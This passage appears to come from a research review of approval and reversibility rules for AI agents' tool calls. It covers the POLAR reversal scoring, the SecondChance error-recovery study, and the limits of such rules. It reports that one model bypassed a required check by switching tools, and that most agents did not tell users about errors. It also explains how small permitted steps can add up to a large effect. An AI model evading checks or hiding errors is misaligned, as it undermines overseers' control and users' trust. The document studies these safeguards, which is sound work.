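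The five classes therefore did not reduce interruptions here. Both rules require approval about 1.6 times per run, or for more than a fifth of all calls. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an approval request under the new rule. If each request took a person 30 seconds, the 1,209 runs would need about 16 hours of attention. Requiring approval only for high-severity calls cuts requests by about 43% but misses 20 of the 29 attack calls. The replay also can't show whether people would read the requests carefully or approve them by habit.

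Saving a copy before the agent acts removed only one approval request from the ordinary runs, even though it can make an irreversible edit restorable. But 1,112 of those runs simulated customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies, where most changes are to bookings and orders. A coding agent that mainly edits private files could benefit much more.

Reads can also have less obvious downsides for the agent itself. *Seen Is Set in Stone*, which tests agents on time-travel puzzles, found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 read a record that could block its own plan in 56% of episodes. A short reminder under every record cut this to 1%, even though the reminder did not identify which records to avoid. The puzzles are artificial, but the result suggests that warnings attached to individual calls may work better than one general instruction.

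### Searching for a way back

Fixed labels can't take account of whether an undo is available at a particular moment. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe software that looks for one before each call that would change something. For every tool, a person first writes down which other tool reverses it and how confident they are in that reversal, as a weight w between 0 and 1. The score φ for each step depends on the kind of reversal:

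- An exact inverse scores w.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- A step that compensates with some loss scores w × (1 − loss).
- An irreversible step, or one with effects outside the system, scores 0.

The score for a whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

**φ(sequence) = min φ(step)**

POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete reversal or if the score is below 0.80. If w is 0.9 and cancelling a booking loses 5% of its value, the score is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the booking can go ahead. If cancelling loses 20%, the score is 0.72, and POLAR blocks it. POLAR takes the minimum rather than an average, so many reversible steps cannot offset one irreversible step.

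Kang and colleagues tested six models as customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a phone company. POLAR raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, it raised the scores of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 points but lowered those of the two stronger ones. On shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked 150 of that model's attempts to process returns because returns have effects outside the system, even though customers may legitimately ask for them.

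Even the gains on airline tasks may not come from the search. In a separate test on these tasks, the researchers let POLAR count only exact inverses. The airline's tools have none, so POLAR refused almost every change. The average score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Weak agents may have been making changes they shouldn't have, in which case almost any obstacle would help. The scores measure only completed tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether POLAR also prevented harm.

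### Repair after the fact

A policy of acting first and undoing later requires somebody to notice the mistake and fix it. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, studied whether agents do this themselves. They collected 129 errors that agents had made during simulated tasks, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. Twelve models then took over from the moment after each error. Each model tried each error four times, with a different amount of help: none, a notice that there was an error, the location of the error, or a repair plan. (Two of the models tackled only 75 of the errors.)

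A complete recovery meant fixing the error, finishing the task and leaving protected data intact. If there was a user, the agent also had to mention the error to them. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with a repair plan, compared with averages of 2% and 5% across all models. Telling an agent that it had inherited an error, or even pointing to the faulty step, made almost no difference for most models.

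The researchers demonstrated a fix for 57 of these errors, proved that 15 were impossible to fix, and could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable. Even among the errors with a known fix, the best model completed only 54% of recoveries with a plan, and 12 were never corrected by any model. Most of the models were open-weight and many were small, so the averages are a poor guide to how the strongest agents perform.

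In class R1, the agent acts first and notifies someone afterwards, so it matters whether a possible repair is actually made. In the customer-service tasks, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of its runs without a repair plan. No other model did so in more than 6%. The software that runs the call should therefore send the notice instead of the agent, because it can do so every time.

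Some errors also become impossible to fix during a run. The researchers examined 30 recorded runs step by step, and in nine cases they could identify exactly when this happened. In all nine, it was at the mistaken action itself, so only a check before the call can help with errors like these. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end of the run, so a later review could have caught them.

### Sorting calls without a baseline

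These rules resemble relative reachability, which also penalizes an agent for changes it can't reverse. But relative reachability compares the agent's world with a baseline, while an approval rule usually depends only on the call and the state just before it, so the designer doesn't need a simulator or a forecast of what would have happened otherwise. People write the labels in advance, so an agent can't lower its penalty by changing its own predictions, though it may still find a way around the rule. In one AgentAbstain task, Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed a required check by using a different tool.

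Because these rules are simple, they can miss differences in impact. An agent that orders breakfast online would need the same approval for apricots as for biscuits, even if it knew that the man's vote would decide an election. A penalty on foreseeable impact could distinguish between the two orders. Reversibility also doesn't account for size, since refunding one customer and refunding ten thousand may both be compensable. Waghmare and Sufi accept that a compensable action can do serious harm and don't intend their classes to replace limits on severity. Most of these rules also apply to each call separately, so an agent can build up a large effect from small permitted steps, though the session guard takes earlier reads into account.

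Without a baseline, an approval rule also treats waiting as harmless. Suppose an agent notices at 11 p.m. that a duplicate payment will become final at midnight. Cancelling it requires approval, but the owner is asleep, so the rule blocks the cancellation even though waiting makes the payment irreversible. Owners can approve some emergency steps in advance, such as cancelling a payment that has an exact duplicate, but only if they anticipate them. A controller that adjusts its penalty weight as the agent works would not solve this, because it responds to losses that have already happened.

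Changing the tools can reduce the risk and the number of approval requests. Zhai and colleagues recommend adding ways to undo or compensate for actions and moving irreversible steps to the end of a task. An email program could hold each message for ten minutes, and a database could keep deleted records for a month, giving people time to correct a mistake without approving every call. If PocketOS had kept backups that the agent had no permission to delete, the company could have restored its data.
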